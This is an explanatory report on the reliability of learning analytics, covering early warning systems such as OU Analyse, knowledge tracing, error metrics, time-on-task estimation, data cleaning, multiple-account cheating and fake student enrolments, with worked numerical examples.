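# Reliability of learning analytics: accurate predictions, bias between student groups and dependable student data

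## What learning analytics systems predict and what makes them reliable

Learning analytics is the collection and analysis of data about learners and their settings to understand and improve learning. Most of the data come from software that students already use, such as the website where a university posts readings and collects assignments, or a program that teaches mathematics. The software keeps log data, a record of who did what and when. Institutions use these records to compute measures, such as time spent studying, and predictions, such as who will probably fail a course. *5 Ways AI Is Reshaping Student Success* (Bay, 2026) reports that AI is changing how colleges identify students who need help. Whether a college should act on the results depends on how reliable they are, but "reliable" has several meanings in this field, and a system can be reliable in one sense and not in another.

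### Kinds of system

An early warning system scores students by their risk of failing or leaving and flags those at high risk. The Open University, a British distance-learning university, runs one called OU Analyse. It updates each student's predicted risk of failing the next assignment every week, and tutors and support staff use these predictions to decide whom to help. The predictions come from models trained on earlier runs of the same course, and they draw on students' demographic details and daily records of their activity on the university's learning website. According to the Open University's *OU Analyse Dashboard* page, the project began in 2014 with two introductory courses, and by 2020 tutors on every undergraduate course had access.

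Knowledge tracing uses a student's answers to estimate which individual skills the student has mastered, and a tutoring program can use the estimate to choose what the student works on next. MATHia, a mathematics program from Carnegie Learning, keeps a student on a set of skills until the estimates indicate mastery of all of them or the student reaches a maximum number of problems.

Bayesian knowledge tracing, the classic method, estimates the probability that a student has mastered each skill. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) sets it out in full. For each skill, the student is in one of two hidden states, mastered or not. Let *m* be the current probability of mastery, *s* the chance of a slip (a wrong answer despite mastery), *g* the chance of a correct guess without mastery, and *t* the chance of learning the skill at each step. After a correct answer, the probability of mastery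 becomes *m*(1 − *s*) / [*m*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *m*)*g*]. After a wrong answer, it becomes *ms* / [*ms* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *g*)]. The method then adds *t* times the remaining probability of non-mastery to allow for learning from practice.

*BEAGLE* (2026), which describes a system for simulating learners, gives standard values of *m* = 0.10 at the start, *t* = 0.25, *s* = 0.05 and *g* = 0.20. One correct answer lifts the estimate from 10% to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.180), or about 35%, and the learning step takes it to 51%. Two more correct answers bring it to 87% and then 98%. Even a wrong first answer raises the estimate overall, because it drops below 1% but the learning step then lifts it to about 26%. So the result depends heavily on the chosen values, and Pradhan and colleagues point out that quite different values can fit the same answers equally well.

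Behaviour detectors infer what a student is doing from patterns in the log. Two common targets are being off task and "gaming the system", which means exploiting the software to get through exercises, for instance by clicking through hints until the answer appears. *A review of main issues regarding validity, reliability, generalizability, transferability, and applicability* (Hershkovitz and Alexandron, 2025) describes both as extensively studied. Engagement monitors are simpler. Jisc's *Learning analytics* service for British institutions, for example, combines attendance, online activity and assignment submissions into one view with traffic-light indicators, so that staff can notice when a student begins to withdraw.

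The outputs of these systems differ in how easily they can be checked. A prediction that a student will fail can be compared with the result at the end of term. Mastery can't be observed directly, so an estimate of it can only be tested by whether the student gets the next question right. *Defining the Scope of Learning Analytics* (2025) notes that Bayesian knowledge tracing uses only correct and incorrect answers, so it can't distinguish a student who looked the answer up from one who knew it. To check a detector of off-task behaviour, someone has to watch students and compare what they see with the software's output.

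### From a click to an adviser's decision

Hlosta, Herodotou and colleagues (2020), in *Disproved predictions of at-risk students*, interviewed 27 Open University students for whom OU Analyse had made confident but incorrect predictions. One had downloaded the course materials and worked offline. "I am not interacting with the website as much as other people," the student explained.

The learning website logged each click but not the hours students spent with downloaded files, so the record was incomplete before any calculation began. The university's own files can also have gaps. For three interviewees, the data available to OU Analyse did not include their extensions to the assignment deadline.

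Learning analytics software turns logs of students' clicks into numbers such as clicks per week, which people treat as measures of engagement. These numbers understate the engagement of students who study from paper or downloaded files. They also depend on choices made in processing the logs, such as how long a pause can last and still count as study time.

The model combines the activity measures with earlier results, the number of courses the student is taking, demographic details and whether the student is repeating the course. It returns a score between 0 and 1. Two weeks before the first deadline, this student's score for not submitting was at least 0.85. On the available measures, the student resembled earlier students who had dropped out. Some causes of dropping out are missing from the data. Of the 13 interviewees who were predicted to submit but did not, four had trouble with their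 student finance, so the university added loan data to the model.

Someone has to choose the risk score above which the system flags a student. Lowering this cut-off produces more false alarms, meaning flagged students who would have succeeded, while raising it misses more students who then fail or leave. The offline student would have been a false alarm, because they scored far above any likely cut-off and then submitted the assignment.

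A tutor reads the list and decides whether to contact the student. In this case, briefly asking how the student was studying would have shown whether they needed help. But the tutor may never open the list. *Stakeholder Responsibility for Building Trustworthy Learning Analytics in the AI-Era* (Svetec, Divjak and colleagues, 2025) reports from a decade of research at the Open University that fewer than half of teachers regularly use such dashboards, partly because they doubt the data and are unsure what to do about a flag. A tutor who does look and contacts the student can also learn things that the logs don't contain. *Predictive learning analytics*, a blog post from SoLAR, the field's research society, describes a real student, renamed Emma, who scored 100% and 86% on her first two assignments and was expecting a baby, which she had not told the university.

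Only 27 of the 527 students invited volunteered, so the interviews show what kinds of error occur but not how often. The accompanying analysis of past predictions gives firmer evidence about one kind of error. Of 212 students who were predicted with high confidence not to submit but whose activity passed a set level in the final week, 164 submitted. The model made its predictions too early to take that activity into account. A false alarm can still be useful. Two interviewees who were repeating a course submitted the first assignment, contrary to the prediction, but later failed the course, so their tutors would have done well to heed the warning.

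### The senses of "reliable"

In measurement theory, reliability means consistency. Hershkovitz and Alexandron give the example of a test on adding fractions, which should produce much the same score at 9 a.m. as at 4 p.m. Consistency is harder to achieve with log data because students choose when and where they work. In one study they cite, students working at home took longer, went more slowly and scored higher than students working at school, so the same pace may mean different things in the two places.

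A measure is valid if it captures what it is meant to measure. Click counts are consistent, since anyone who recounts them gets the same total, but they are not a valid measure of study for a student who works offline. Hershkovitz and Alexandron distinguish several tests of validity. One is whether the calculation is reasonable on its face. A common measure of video watching runs from when a student presses play until the video ends or the student does something else, so it doesn't show whether anyone was looking at the screen. Another test is whether the measure covers the whole concept. Engagement has emotional, cognitive and behavioural sides, and logs mostly capture the behavioural one. Other tests are whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing and whether it behaves as theory predicts. The evidence on agreement is mixed. Studies have found that log-based measures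 often diverge from students' own reports of how they study, though this alone doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

Predictive accuracy is separate from validity, because an invalid measure can still predict well. If most students who rarely click do drop out, clicks are a useful warning sign even though they measure study poorly, but the minority who study in other ways will be wrongly flagged. Reliability therefore has a fourth sense, equal performance across groups of students, because a model that is accurate on average may make many more errors for one group than for another.

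The last sense is stability in new settings. Hershkovitz and Alexandron distinguish generalizability, whether a finding holds for the whole population that supplied the sample, from transferability, whether it holds somewhere else. For a model that predicts success in introductory computer science and was built on data from twenty American colleges, generalizability means that it works at all American colleges, while transferability means that it works for an advanced course or in another country. The evidence is mixed. Observers found different rates of off-task behaviour and gaming the system in the United States and the Philippines, while another study found that Bayesian knowledge tracing transferred well between demographic groups. There seems to be no general rule, so a model needs to be checked for each new use.

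Svetec and Divjak have tried to group such concerns under the term "trustworthy learning analytics". Svetec and colleagues distinguish trust, which is a person's belief, from trustworthiness, which is a more measurable quality of the system. By their definition, trustworthy analytics respect law and ethics, rest on "non-biased data and algorithms, transparently used", and help all learners reach the intended outcomes. CARNET's *Aspects of trustworthiness of learning analytics*, a Croatian training text, summarises the scheme as having a social side, which covers ethics and law, and a technological side, which covers data, algorithms and infrastructure. Data and algorithms are on the technological side because they determine how accurate and fair the results are. Transparency and accountability apply to both sides.

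Letting students refuse the use of their data is an ethical requirement, but if some groups refuse more often than others, the remaining data can give biased results. The framework, which grew out of a literature review and discussions among experts, is a sensible list of things to ask about, but it does not include a test of whether a given algorithm is "non-biased". Such a test requires counting the algorithm's errors.

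### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 students, of whom 200 will fail. An early warning system flags 250 students, and 150 of those do fail.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 150 | 50 (missed students) | 200 |
| Succeed | 100 (false alarms) | 700 | 800 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all students who fail (200 / 1,000, or 20%). Precision is the share of flagged students who fail (150 / 250, or 60%). Recall is the share of failing students whom the system flagged (150 / 200, or 75%). The false alarm rate is the share of succeeding students whom the system flagged (100 / 800, or 12.5%). People can easily confuse this rate with the share of flags that are false alarms (100 / 250, or 40%), which is the figure a tutor working through the list will notice.

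Accuracy, the share of all students whom the system sorted correctly, is (150 + 700) / 1,000, or 85%. A system that flagged nobody would score 80% without helping anyone, because it would be right about all 800 students who succeed. Similarly, in the real data analysed by Hlosta and colleagues, 95% of 38,073 confident predictions were correct, but predicting that everyone would submit would have been correct in 89% of those cases. Precision and recall are more informative. With the cut-off at 0.5, OU Analyse had a precision of 68% and a recall of 59%, so about a third of its flags were false alarms and it missed about four in ten of the students who did not submit.

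Unlike all these figures, AUC (area under the curve) does not change with the cut-off, because it depends only on the order in which a model ranks students. It is the chance that a randomly chosen student who fails has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen student who succeeds. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two students who fail have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three who succeed have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each failing student with each succeeding one gives six pairs. The failing student has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. OU Analyse had an AUC of 0.89.

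A model can rank students well and still give misleading probabilities. Halving every score in that example leaves the AUC at 0.83, but a student whose risk was 90% now appears to have a risk of 45%. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 50 students a 30% risk of failing and 15 of them fail, it is well calibrated for that group. If 25 fail, it has understated the risk. Hlosta and colleagues found that OU Analyse's scores were well calibrated from 0.85 upwards but less dependable between 0.80 and 0.85, so they counted only scores of at least 0.85 as confident.

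Research papers usually report errors as "false positives" and "false negatives", but they differ in which outcome they count as positive. Hlosta and colleagues count not submitting as positive, so their false positive is a student who submitted after the model predicted they would not. In a paper that counts passing or graduating as positive, the same student would be a false negative. Anyone comparing error rates from two papers should first check which outcome each counts as positive. From here on, "false alarm" means a flagged student who would have succeeded, and "missed student" means one who was not flagged and then failed or left, whatever label the original paper used.

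## Turning records of student activity into dependable measures

Counting errors takes the model's inputs for granted. Those inputs start as raw logs, and people have to turn the logs into measures before any model can use them. The work goes in this order:

1. Define the construct, meaning the quality that the measure should capture, such as effort.
2. Choose indicators, the recorded actions that should reflect it.
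3. Specify the calculation, including what to do with awkward cases.
4. Clean the records.
5. Test whether the measure is consistent and valid.
6. Document every choice, so that someone else can repeat the work.

*Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026), a tutorial on logs from digital tests, notes that decisions like those in the third and fourth steps can strongly affect later results, and that few studies have evaluated such decisions systematically.

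### From a concept to a calculation

Universities that want to measure student effort usually use time on task, the time a student spends on learning activities, and take it from the log of a learning website such as Moodle. Kovanović, Gašević and colleagues (2015), in *Does Time-on-task Estimation Matter?*, treat time away from the website as "off-system", because students may still be studying then. The log therefore supports a narrower measure, active time on the website, and treating this as effort requires a further assumption.

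*Process mining for self-regulated learning assessment in e-learning* (2024), a study of 101 undergraduates in northern Spain, sorted Moodle events into types of activity and counted viewing a page, a file or a link as "learning". The log records only that a student opened these things, so the label depends on the researchers' judgement. Hershkovitz and Alexandron recommend stating which parts of a concept a measure covers and which it leaves out. They cite a study that defined creativity as fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration but measured only originality.

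Moodle stores the time of each event but not its duration, so analysts estimate time on task by subtracting each timestamp from the next. This works badly at the end of a visit. If a student closes the browser, the next record may be a login the following morning, and subtraction would count the whole night as time on task.

Moodle logs most events when they begin but some when they end. A student who opens a discussion, reads it and writes a reply leaves one record on opening the discussion and another on submitting the reply. Rotelli and Monreale (2023) explain in *Processing and Understanding Moodle Log Data and Their Temporal Dimension* that the time between two such records includes both the reading and the writing. An analyst who doesn't know this will count the writing time as reading.

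### Time on task under three cut-offs

Here is an invented log for one student, Ana.

| Time | Recorded action | Minutes to next record |
|---|---|---|
| 19:00 | Opens first reading | 8 |
| 19:08 | Opens practice quiz | 6 |
| 19:14 | Opens second reading | 28 |
| 19:42 | Opens assignment page | 5 |
| 19:47 | Logs out | |

Ana may have spent the 28 minutes reading closely or eating dinner. A common rule is to set a cut-off and count any longer gap as equal to it. With a cut-off of 10 minutes, Ana's total is 8 + 6 + 10 + 5, or 29 minutes. With a cut-off of 15 minutes, it is 34 minutes. With a cut-off of 30 minutes, the whole gap counts and the total is 47 minutes.

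Ben, a classmate, clicks often, with gaps of 9, 9, 8 and 7 minutes. Another classmate, Chloe, reads long pages, with gaps of 12, 14 and 13 minutes.

| Cut-off | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Most to least time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 29 | 33 | 30 | Ben, Chloe, Ana |
| 15 minutes | 34 | 33 | 39 | Chloe, Ana, Ben |
| 30 minutes | 47 | 33 | 39 | Ana, Chloe, Ben |

Each cut-off puts a different student first, and Ben goes from first to last although his total never changes. The treatment of long gaps also affects the totals. Some analysts end the session at a long gap and discard the gap. Under that rule, a 10-minute cut-off gives Chloe no study time.

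Kovanović and colleagues applied 15 rules for estimating time spent from the gaps between logged actions to the records of 81 students in an online master's course in software engineering. For each rule, they predicted final grades from the time spent on five activities and calculated R², the share of the variation in grades that the predictions account for. R² was 0.06 with the raw gaps and 0.28 with a rule that replaced the duration of each session's last action, and of every action longer than 10 minutes, with the student's average for that kind of action. With five measures and 81 students, random numbers would produce an R² of about 0.06 on average, so the choice of rule determined whether the researchers found any relationship.

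The choice also changed the apparent relationship between grades and time spent viewing course materials, so a lecturer could draw different conclusions from the same log. With the raw gaps, viewing time had almost no relation to grades after allowing for the other activities (a standardised coefficient of 0.05, where 0 means no relation). With the highest-scoring rule, the coefficient was −0.43, meaning that students who spent longer on the materials tended to get lower grades.

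The rule with the highest R² doesn't necessarily measure time best. The rule that best predicted final grades was among the worst for an assignment on the course readings, where its R² was 0.05, compared with 0.17 for the best rule. With 15 rules and only 81 students, some rules will have a high R² by chance. Kovanović and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models with high R² are overfitting, meaning that they fit accidents of this data. Finding out would require observing what students were actually doing.

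The effect was smaller in nine first-year courses that mixed classroom and online teaching, with about 4,000 students. R² varied by 0.05 on average between rules, compared with 0.15 across the five outcomes in the online course. These models also included plain counts, such as the number of assignments submitted, which don't depend on a cut-off. Including such counts is an easy way to protect against a badly chosen rule.

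Researchers have no agreed cut-off for inactivity. Kovanović and colleagues cite a study of tutoring software that used 80 seconds to detect off-task behaviour and a study of online group work that ended a session only after seven hours of inactivity. *Understanding Self-Regulated Learning Behavior Among High and Low Dropout Risk Students* (2025) notes that no set rule exists. Its analysis kept unusually long sessions, which earlier researchers had removed as probable errors, because some could come from deeply engaged students.

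One improvement is to vary the limit. *Time-on-Task Estimation by data-driven Outlier Detection based on Learning Activities* (Rotelli and Monreale, 2022) sets a separate limit for each kind of activity, since reading an article normally takes longer than checking a deadline. Rushkin (2018) worked from timestamps alone but allowed for differences between users. These methods would treat Chloe more fairly, although timestamps cannot show what Ana did for 28 minutes.

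More detailed records help in some subjects. *Fine-Grained Versus Coarse-Grained Data for Estimating Time-on-Task in Learning Programming* used keystroke logs of programming assignments from a course. It suggests that differences in how researchers calculate time on task may partly explain why their findings conflict.

### Duplicates, broken joins and clock errors

The first step in cleaning the data is to remove records that don't belong in it. The Spanish study deleted duplicates and the records of instructors, administrators and test accounts. It also filtered out actions irrelevant to its purpose, such as checking the calendar. Records made by cheats, bots or AI agents are harder to spot because they look like student work.

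Duplicates can arise when a browser sends the same action twice or when an export repeats a row. Two similar rows may also record two separate attempts, so an analyst needs to know how the software writes its log before deleting anything. Leaving duplicates in exaggerates activity and can also cause other problems, as a well-known case in knowledge tracing showed.

Duplicate rows in a widely used dataset made deep knowledge tracing, which uses a neural network to predict students' next answers, look better than it was. The dataset, collected in 2009 from the online mathematics platform ASSISTments, had become a standard test for such methods. According to *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?*, the inventors of deep knowledge tracing reported a 25% gain in AUC over Bayesian knowledge tracing on two real datasets. On the ASSISTments data, the advantage over older methods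 was about 20 percentage points of AUC. A later comparison reproduced the original result, but the claimed gain disappeared once the duplicates were properly accounted for.

Repeated rows can inflate a model's score. Some datasets list an answer once for each skill that the question involves. If students answer 100 questions, 40 of which involve two skills, the file has 140 rows. A model might correctly predict 70 of the 100 answers and copy the 40 repeats from the row above. It would then get 110 of 140 rows right, or 79%, although its accuracy on new questions is still 70%. *Addressing Label Leakage in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2024) found that neural networks can learn to do this by detecting which rows belong to the same question. Deleting the repeats would lose the information about the second skill, so it is better to merge each pair into one row that lists both skills.

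Joining data sets can also cause errors. A university usually has to match its learning website's records with grades and enrolment data from other systems, and the match fails if the systems identify students differently. For example, a spreadsheet might turn student number 00417 into 417. Depending on how the analyst joins the data, that student is then either missing from the data or appears to have done nothing all term. The basic check is to count students and records before and after each join and investigate any that have no match.

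Sharma, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026) provide a good example of such a check in *Insights on Student Learning from Live Classroom Polls*. They analysed 340,668 answers to live polls in an online internship programme, preparing the data on students and the data on questions separately. When they matched the two, the number of responses agreed exactly for 498 of 505 polls and differed by more than two for only one. One remaining weakness is that they identified people by email address, so anyone who joined from two addresses would count as two learners.

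Clock errors are common where records come from several systems. One system may store local time while another stores universal time, and a phone may have the wrong time. Typical symptoms are assignments that seem to have been submitted before they opened and negative gaps between events. Analysts should convert all times to one time zone and, where they can, use timestamps from the server instead of the student's device.

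Sometimes a measure can work despite a gap in the records. The polling software that Sharma and colleagues studied recorded when each answer arrived but not when the poll opened, so they couldn't calculate reaction times. Instead, they ranked students from earliest to latest within each poll. Because each poll opened at the same time for everyone, this gives the same order as ranking by reaction time.

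### When records are missing

When a log shows no activity, the student may have done nothing, or may have worked from a book or a downloaded file, like the Open University student whom OU Analyse expected to drop out. The software may also have failed to record the work. Rotelli and Monreale (2023) note that learning websites increasingly run functions in the student's browser instead of on the server. This makes the site more pleasant to use but produces fewer meaningful records, so a redesign can look like a fall in engagement.

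Analysts usually fill in missing data or delete the students who have it, and either choice can change the results drastically. In *Analysis of Bias in Student Modelling and Prediction Using Learning Analytics*, Moreno-Marcos, Ramirez-Arrabe and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of 35 graded exercises in an open online course on Java programming. This method places exercises and students on one scale. Roughly, an exercise has a difficulty of 1 if a student with an ability of 1 has an even chance of getting it right, and an ability of 0 is about average for the students in the data.

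About 90% of the 88,324 students never attempted a graded exercise. Including every student, with a zero for each skipped exercise, gave an average difficulty of 2.27, which made the exercises look too hard for almost everyone. Keeping only the 8,708 students who had tried at least one exercise lowered the average to 0.7. Among the 1,371 who answered every exercise, it was −1.21, which made the exercises look easy. Moreno-Marcos and colleagues consider the middle group the most balanced choice, but the right group depends on which students the measure is for.

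Deleting data can also make a prediction model look more accurate than it is. When the same researchers removed students from the training data as they dropped out, the typical error in predicted grades in week 7 fell from 0.075 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing these students may be reasonable when predicting the grades of those who stay, but it would be useless in an early warning system, which is meant to find the students who leave.

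Missing records harm particular groups when the reasons they are missing are related to both the group and the outcome. Suppose two groups each have 100 students, 20 of whom fail, and some students decline to have their data used. In group A, 10 decline, of whom 2 fail, leaving 18 failures among 90 students, which is still 20%. In group B, 30 decline, of whom 12 fail, leaving 8 failures among 70 students, or 11%. A model trained on the remaining data will tend to understate the risk in group B.

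Deletion distorts a group's failure rate when the missing students fail at a different rate from the rest of that group. A larger number of refusals isn't enough to cause this. If only 6 of the 30 students who refused in group B had failed, the data would show 14 failures among the other 70, and the group's rate would still be 20%. A university can often test for distortion without using individual records, by comparing the failure rate among consenting students with the published rate for the whole course.

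Filling in missing activity records can introduce errors. Suppose students in two groups all study five hours a week, but a faulty database join has lost the records of 40% of one group. Filling the blanks with zeros cuts that group's average to three hours, and a model that treats low activity as a warning sign will wrongly flag more of its students. Filling them with the class average would be right in this case. But if the blanks belonged to students who had stopped studying, the average would hide the students who needed help.

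The first step is to find out why records are missing and to count the missing records separately for each student group. Where the reason stays unclear, analysts can mark which values they filled in and run the analysis under more than one assumption. However, if most of the blanks belong to one group, a model can use the marker as a stand-in for membership of that group. Missing information about group membership also makes it harder to audit for bias.

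### Testing for consistency

Once the records are clean, a split-half test shows whether a measure reflects something stable about each student. The analyst randomly divides each student's records into two halves, calculates the measure on each half and correlates the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that scores from one half do not help predict scores from the other. Because each score uses only half the data, the correlation understates the consistency of the full measure. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this by converting a correlation *r* into 2*r* / (1 + *r*).

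Sharma and colleagues ran this test on how early students answer polls, using 1,785 learners with at least ten polls each. The average correlation over 200 random splits was 0.86, which the formula raises to 0.92. A single poll had a reliability of only 0.21, so the stability comes from averaging over many polls. The researchers also repeated the test within single sessions, where clock drift from day to day could not create a false pattern, and found a correlation of 0.87.

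This is strong evidence that the measure is consistent, but it doesn't show what the measure captures. Half of the polls received 90% of their answers within nine seconds, so a student whose connection always added two seconds would look like a consistently late responder. Sharma and colleagues argue that a failed connection produces no answer rather than a late one, which is true, but a slow connection could still delay answers.

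Splitting records into random halves can't reveal change over time, because each half mixes early and late records. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), a guide to estimating how hard university courses are, therefore describes a second version of the test that compares earlier semesters with later ones. A measure that passes the random test but fails the time-based one probably tracks something real that changes.

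Repeat measurement means calculating the same measure in several periods. In *Starting Seatwork Earlier as a Valid Measure of Student Engagement*, Gurung, Borchers and colleagues (2025) did this each month for 222 school students who used a mathematics tutoring program in class. They reported a coefficient called G, which is the variation between students divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation within students over time. If the variation between students is 8 units and the unexplained variation is 2, G is 8 / 10, or 0.8. By the convention they follow, values above 0.8 are strong, while values between 0.6 and 0.8 are good enough for group trends but should be interpreted cautiously for individuals.

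Total time on task scored 0.94. Delayed start, the number of minutes into the class session before a student begins work, scored 0.76. Early stop, how long before the end of the session a student finishes, scored only 0.51. Early stop probably depends on things outside the student's control, such as the teacher's instructions or how soon the work runs out.

A measure should also change little when the analyst changes arbitrary processing choices. Gurung and colleagues tried cut-offs between 2 and 30 minutes for deciding when a whole class had stopped working. The number of sessions hardly changed, but cut-offs of 10 minutes or more made a few sessions implausibly long, so they chose 7.5 minutes. The effects were large in the online master's course, perhaps because it is clearer when people are working in a timetabled class. An institution should therefore repeat the check on its own data.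 For an early warning system, the most useful result is the number of students whose flag changes when the cut-off does.

### Comparing the measure with other evidence

Total time on task was the most consistent measure in the mathematics classes but one of the least useful. Students' grades from the previous year accounted for 44% of the variation in their final grades, and adding time on task left that figure unchanged. Time on task had a correlation of 0.96 with attendance, which suggests that it mainly recorded how often students were in class. Adding delayed start raised the variation accounted for to 51%, even though delayed start was less consistent. Gurung and colleagues then tested delayed start, relative to classmates, in a different program with 818 students. It again helped to predict test scores, but early stop and idle time did not.

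Besides testing what a measure predicts, researchers can check whether it agrees with other measures, such as students' own reports. Logs often diverge from these reports, as in a study of students' goals that Hershkovitz and Alexandron cite. For engagement, how closely the two agreed depended on when in the course the researchers took the log measure. In the polling data, too, response order was only weakly related to students' self-reports. The two survey items with a detectable relationship had correlations of about −0.11 and −0.13.

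Students may misremember how long they studied, or a questionnaire may measure something broader, such as whether they care about the subject. It makes sense for researchers to decide beforehand which measures should agree and how closely, because they can explain almost any result afterwards.

Direct observation gives a more reliable comparison but is expensive. Kovanović and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which researchers used cameras and eye tracking to watch 58 people study for three hours. On average, each person was distracted 35 times, for a total of 25 minutes. Most of these distractions would probably not show up in a log, where a short distraction looks the same as a short spell of reading. Even with a well-chosen cut-off, the total therefore includes some time when the student was not studying.

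### Documentation and exchange standards

Kovanović and colleagues found that many studies don't explain how they calculated time on task, which makes their results hard to repeat or compare. A usable record includes the definition of the measure, the software version, the date and time zone of the export, the cut-off and the treatment of long gaps. It should also include the number of rows and students removed at each cleaning step, by group where possible. Hershkovitz and Alexandron recommend choosing the tests in advance, so that researchers can't run several and report only the best results.

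They also call for common standards for exchanging data, which would let other researchers reanalyse existing records. Two such standards are already widely used. In xAPI (Experience API), each record contains an actor, a verb and an object, as in "Ana completed quiz 3", and can include a time, a score and details of the setting. Caliper Analytics, from the education technology consortium 1EdTech, has a similar structure but defines more of the vocabulary in advance for activities such as reading, taking tests and using forums. Both provide for a unique identifier on each record, which helps a receiving system recognise duplicates.

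A common format makes records from different products easier to combine, but it doesn't guarantee that the records mean the same thing. One video player might send "completed" when the student reaches the end, and another when 90% of the video has played, and both records would fit the format. The format also can't supply events that the software never sent, such as offline reading.

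## Checking that the records show real students doing their own work

Even a log with no duplicates or gaps can be misleading, because it records an account's activity but not who used the account or where the answers came from. Hershkovitz and Alexandron call this the problem of learner identity. Analysts usually assume, without saying so, that the behaviour in the log explains the student's achievement. This assumption is wrong when a student copies the answers or has software produce them, or when the account's owner never meant to study.

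### Harvesting answers through extra accounts

In 2014 a student on an open online physics course complained to the staff that the site was rejecting an answer it had accepted a week earlier. The question used different random numbers for each account. The student had found the answer in one account and typed it into a second without noticing that the numbers had changed.

*Detecting and Preventing "Multiple-Account" Cheating in Massive Open Online Courses* (Northcutt, Ho and Chuang, 2015) describes how students cheat by using more than one account. A student collects correct answers with a "harvester" account, by guessing or pressing the "Show Answer" button, and then submits them for credit from a "master" account.

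Alexandron, Ruipérez-Valiente and colleagues (2017), in *Copying@Scale*, searched the physics course for such pairs. They first grouped accounts that had shared an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, either directly or through a chain of other accounts. For each correct answer, they checked whether another account in the group had obtained the solution in the previous 24 hours. They then kept only the pairs that met six conditions:

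1. The harvester did not earn a certificate.
2. The pattern appeared on at least 10 questions.
3. It covered more than 5% of the master's correct answers.
4. The master answered at least six of these questions within 30 seconds of opening them.
5. The master used more than 55% of the questions that the harvester had worked on.
6. The copying always went in the same direction.

Together, these conditions removed about 86% of the candidate pairs. The remaining pairs pointed to 65 of the 502 certificate earners, or 12.9%. These 65 people had harvested 17,350 answers, and 3.7% of all certificate earners had obtained most of their correct answers this way. In 78% of cases, the person showed no sign of having tried the question before looking up the answer.

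Nobody confessed, so the researchers had to judge the method's accuracy from the same logs. They examined 10 of the 65 master accounts in detail and considered all 10 guilty. With such a small sample, they could be 90% confident only that at least 52 of the 65 had cheated, so up to 13 could have been innocent. The method developed by Northcutt and his co-authors found only 12 cheats in the same course, all of them among the 65. It required 90% of the matching answers to follow within five minutes, so it could miss people who collected dozens of answers and then entered them all at once. The estimated share of cheats among certificate earners was therefore about 2% with Northcutt's method and about 13% with the other.

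### Removing the cheats from a study of learning

A highly cited study of another online course concluded that doing exercises predicts learning better than watching videos or reading. In 2019, researchers repeated its analysis on the physics course, with and without "fake learners", people who copied through extra accounts or submitted much of their work together with others against the rules. They identified 72 fake learners among 478 certificate earners, after excluding people who had helped test the course.

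| Median | Fake learners | Other learners |
|---|---|---|
| Hours watching videos | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Hours reading | 7.2 | 15.9 |
| Hours on homework pages | 7.7 | 16.0 |
| Seconds per question | 97 | 150 |

The fake learners studied less than everyone else but scored about as well. An analyst who assumed they were genuine would conclude that their way of studying physics was efficient.

The replication split learners at the median on three activities: doing exercises, watching videos and reading pages. With fake learners included, the most successful group did many exercises but little watching or reading. Its average ability was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is roughly the average learner. Without the fake learners, that group's average fell to 0.14, a larger drop than chance would readily explain, and learners who both did exercises and watched videos became the most successful group.

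People who did more exercises performed better in every comparison, with or without the fake learners. Hershkovitz and Alexandron therefore go too far when they summarise the result as showing that cheating could explain the high achievement credited to active learning. The replication mainly weakened the claim that learners can do well on exercises alone. It also removed an apparent negative effect of reading on ability.

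The same researchers repeated a second study, which had correlated time spent on course materials with performance. Removing the fake learners made three of the correlations more positive or less negative, but none changed sign. Cheating therefore distorts some results more than others. The risk is greatest in studies of small, unusual groups, such as fast and successful learners, where cheats are likely to be concentrated. All this evidence comes from one physics course, and the detection methods certainly missed some kinds of cheating.

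### Students who do not exist

Some accounts belong to people who enrol only to steal financial aid. The California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office, which oversees the state's public two-year colleges, distinguishes three stages of this fraud: applying without intending to study, registering for classes, and claiming aid. The second stage matters most for learning analytics because that is when fake students enter the course records.

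According to CalMatters' *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* (2026), the office suspected about 20% of applicants of fraud in 2021, 25% in January 2024 and 34% in spring 2025. Most of these applicants never reached a class, but many did. An Associated Press analysis of colleges' fraud reports for 2024, published in Fortune (2025), counted 1.2 million fraudulent applications and 223,000 suspected fake enrolments.

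The amount of money stolen is a poor measure of how much fake students distort the data. An official quoted in California Insider's *California Community Colleges Consider New Application Fee to Deter Scammers* said only about 0.2% of the fraud reached the financial aid stage. A fake student who registers but is refused aid costs the college little money but still appears in the enrolment figures.

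The problem seems to have eased in 2026. Colleges reported losing just under $1.5 million in federal aid that spring, compared with nearly $5.6 million between January and March 2025. The Los Rios district around Sacramento suspected that 64% of its applications were fraudulent in early 2025, compared with about 12% in spring 2026. These figures count only the fraud that colleges detect, so they also depend on how hard colleges look. An official told CalMatters (2025) that better detection had probably inflated the earlier numbers. The problem has not gone away, though. In November 2026, O'Connor and McWhinney (2026) reported in *Enrollment ‘Fraud Ring’ Forces Some Grossmont-Cuyamaca Online Classes to In-Person Instruction* that a district near San Diego had moved some online classes into classrooms because of suspected fraud.

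Fake students can inflate both a course's failure rate and the apparent recall of a prediction model. Suppose an online course has 40 registered students, of whom 10 are fake and stop all activity in week three. Of the 30 real students, 6 fail, a base rate of 20%. With the fake students counted as failures, the records show 16 failures among 40 students, or 40%. If an early warning system flags all the fake students and 3 of the 6 real students who fail, its recall appears to be 13 / 16, or 81%, although it is 3 / 6, or 50%, for real students.

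Fake students in the training records may also lead a model to learn the wrong warning signs. They claim financial aid, and ABC7 News' *'Ghost students' stealing millions in financial aid from CA community colleges* quotes a college leader who had seen most fraud in self-paced online courses. The model could therefore treat receiving aid or studying online as a sign of dropping out and wrongly flag real students who do either.

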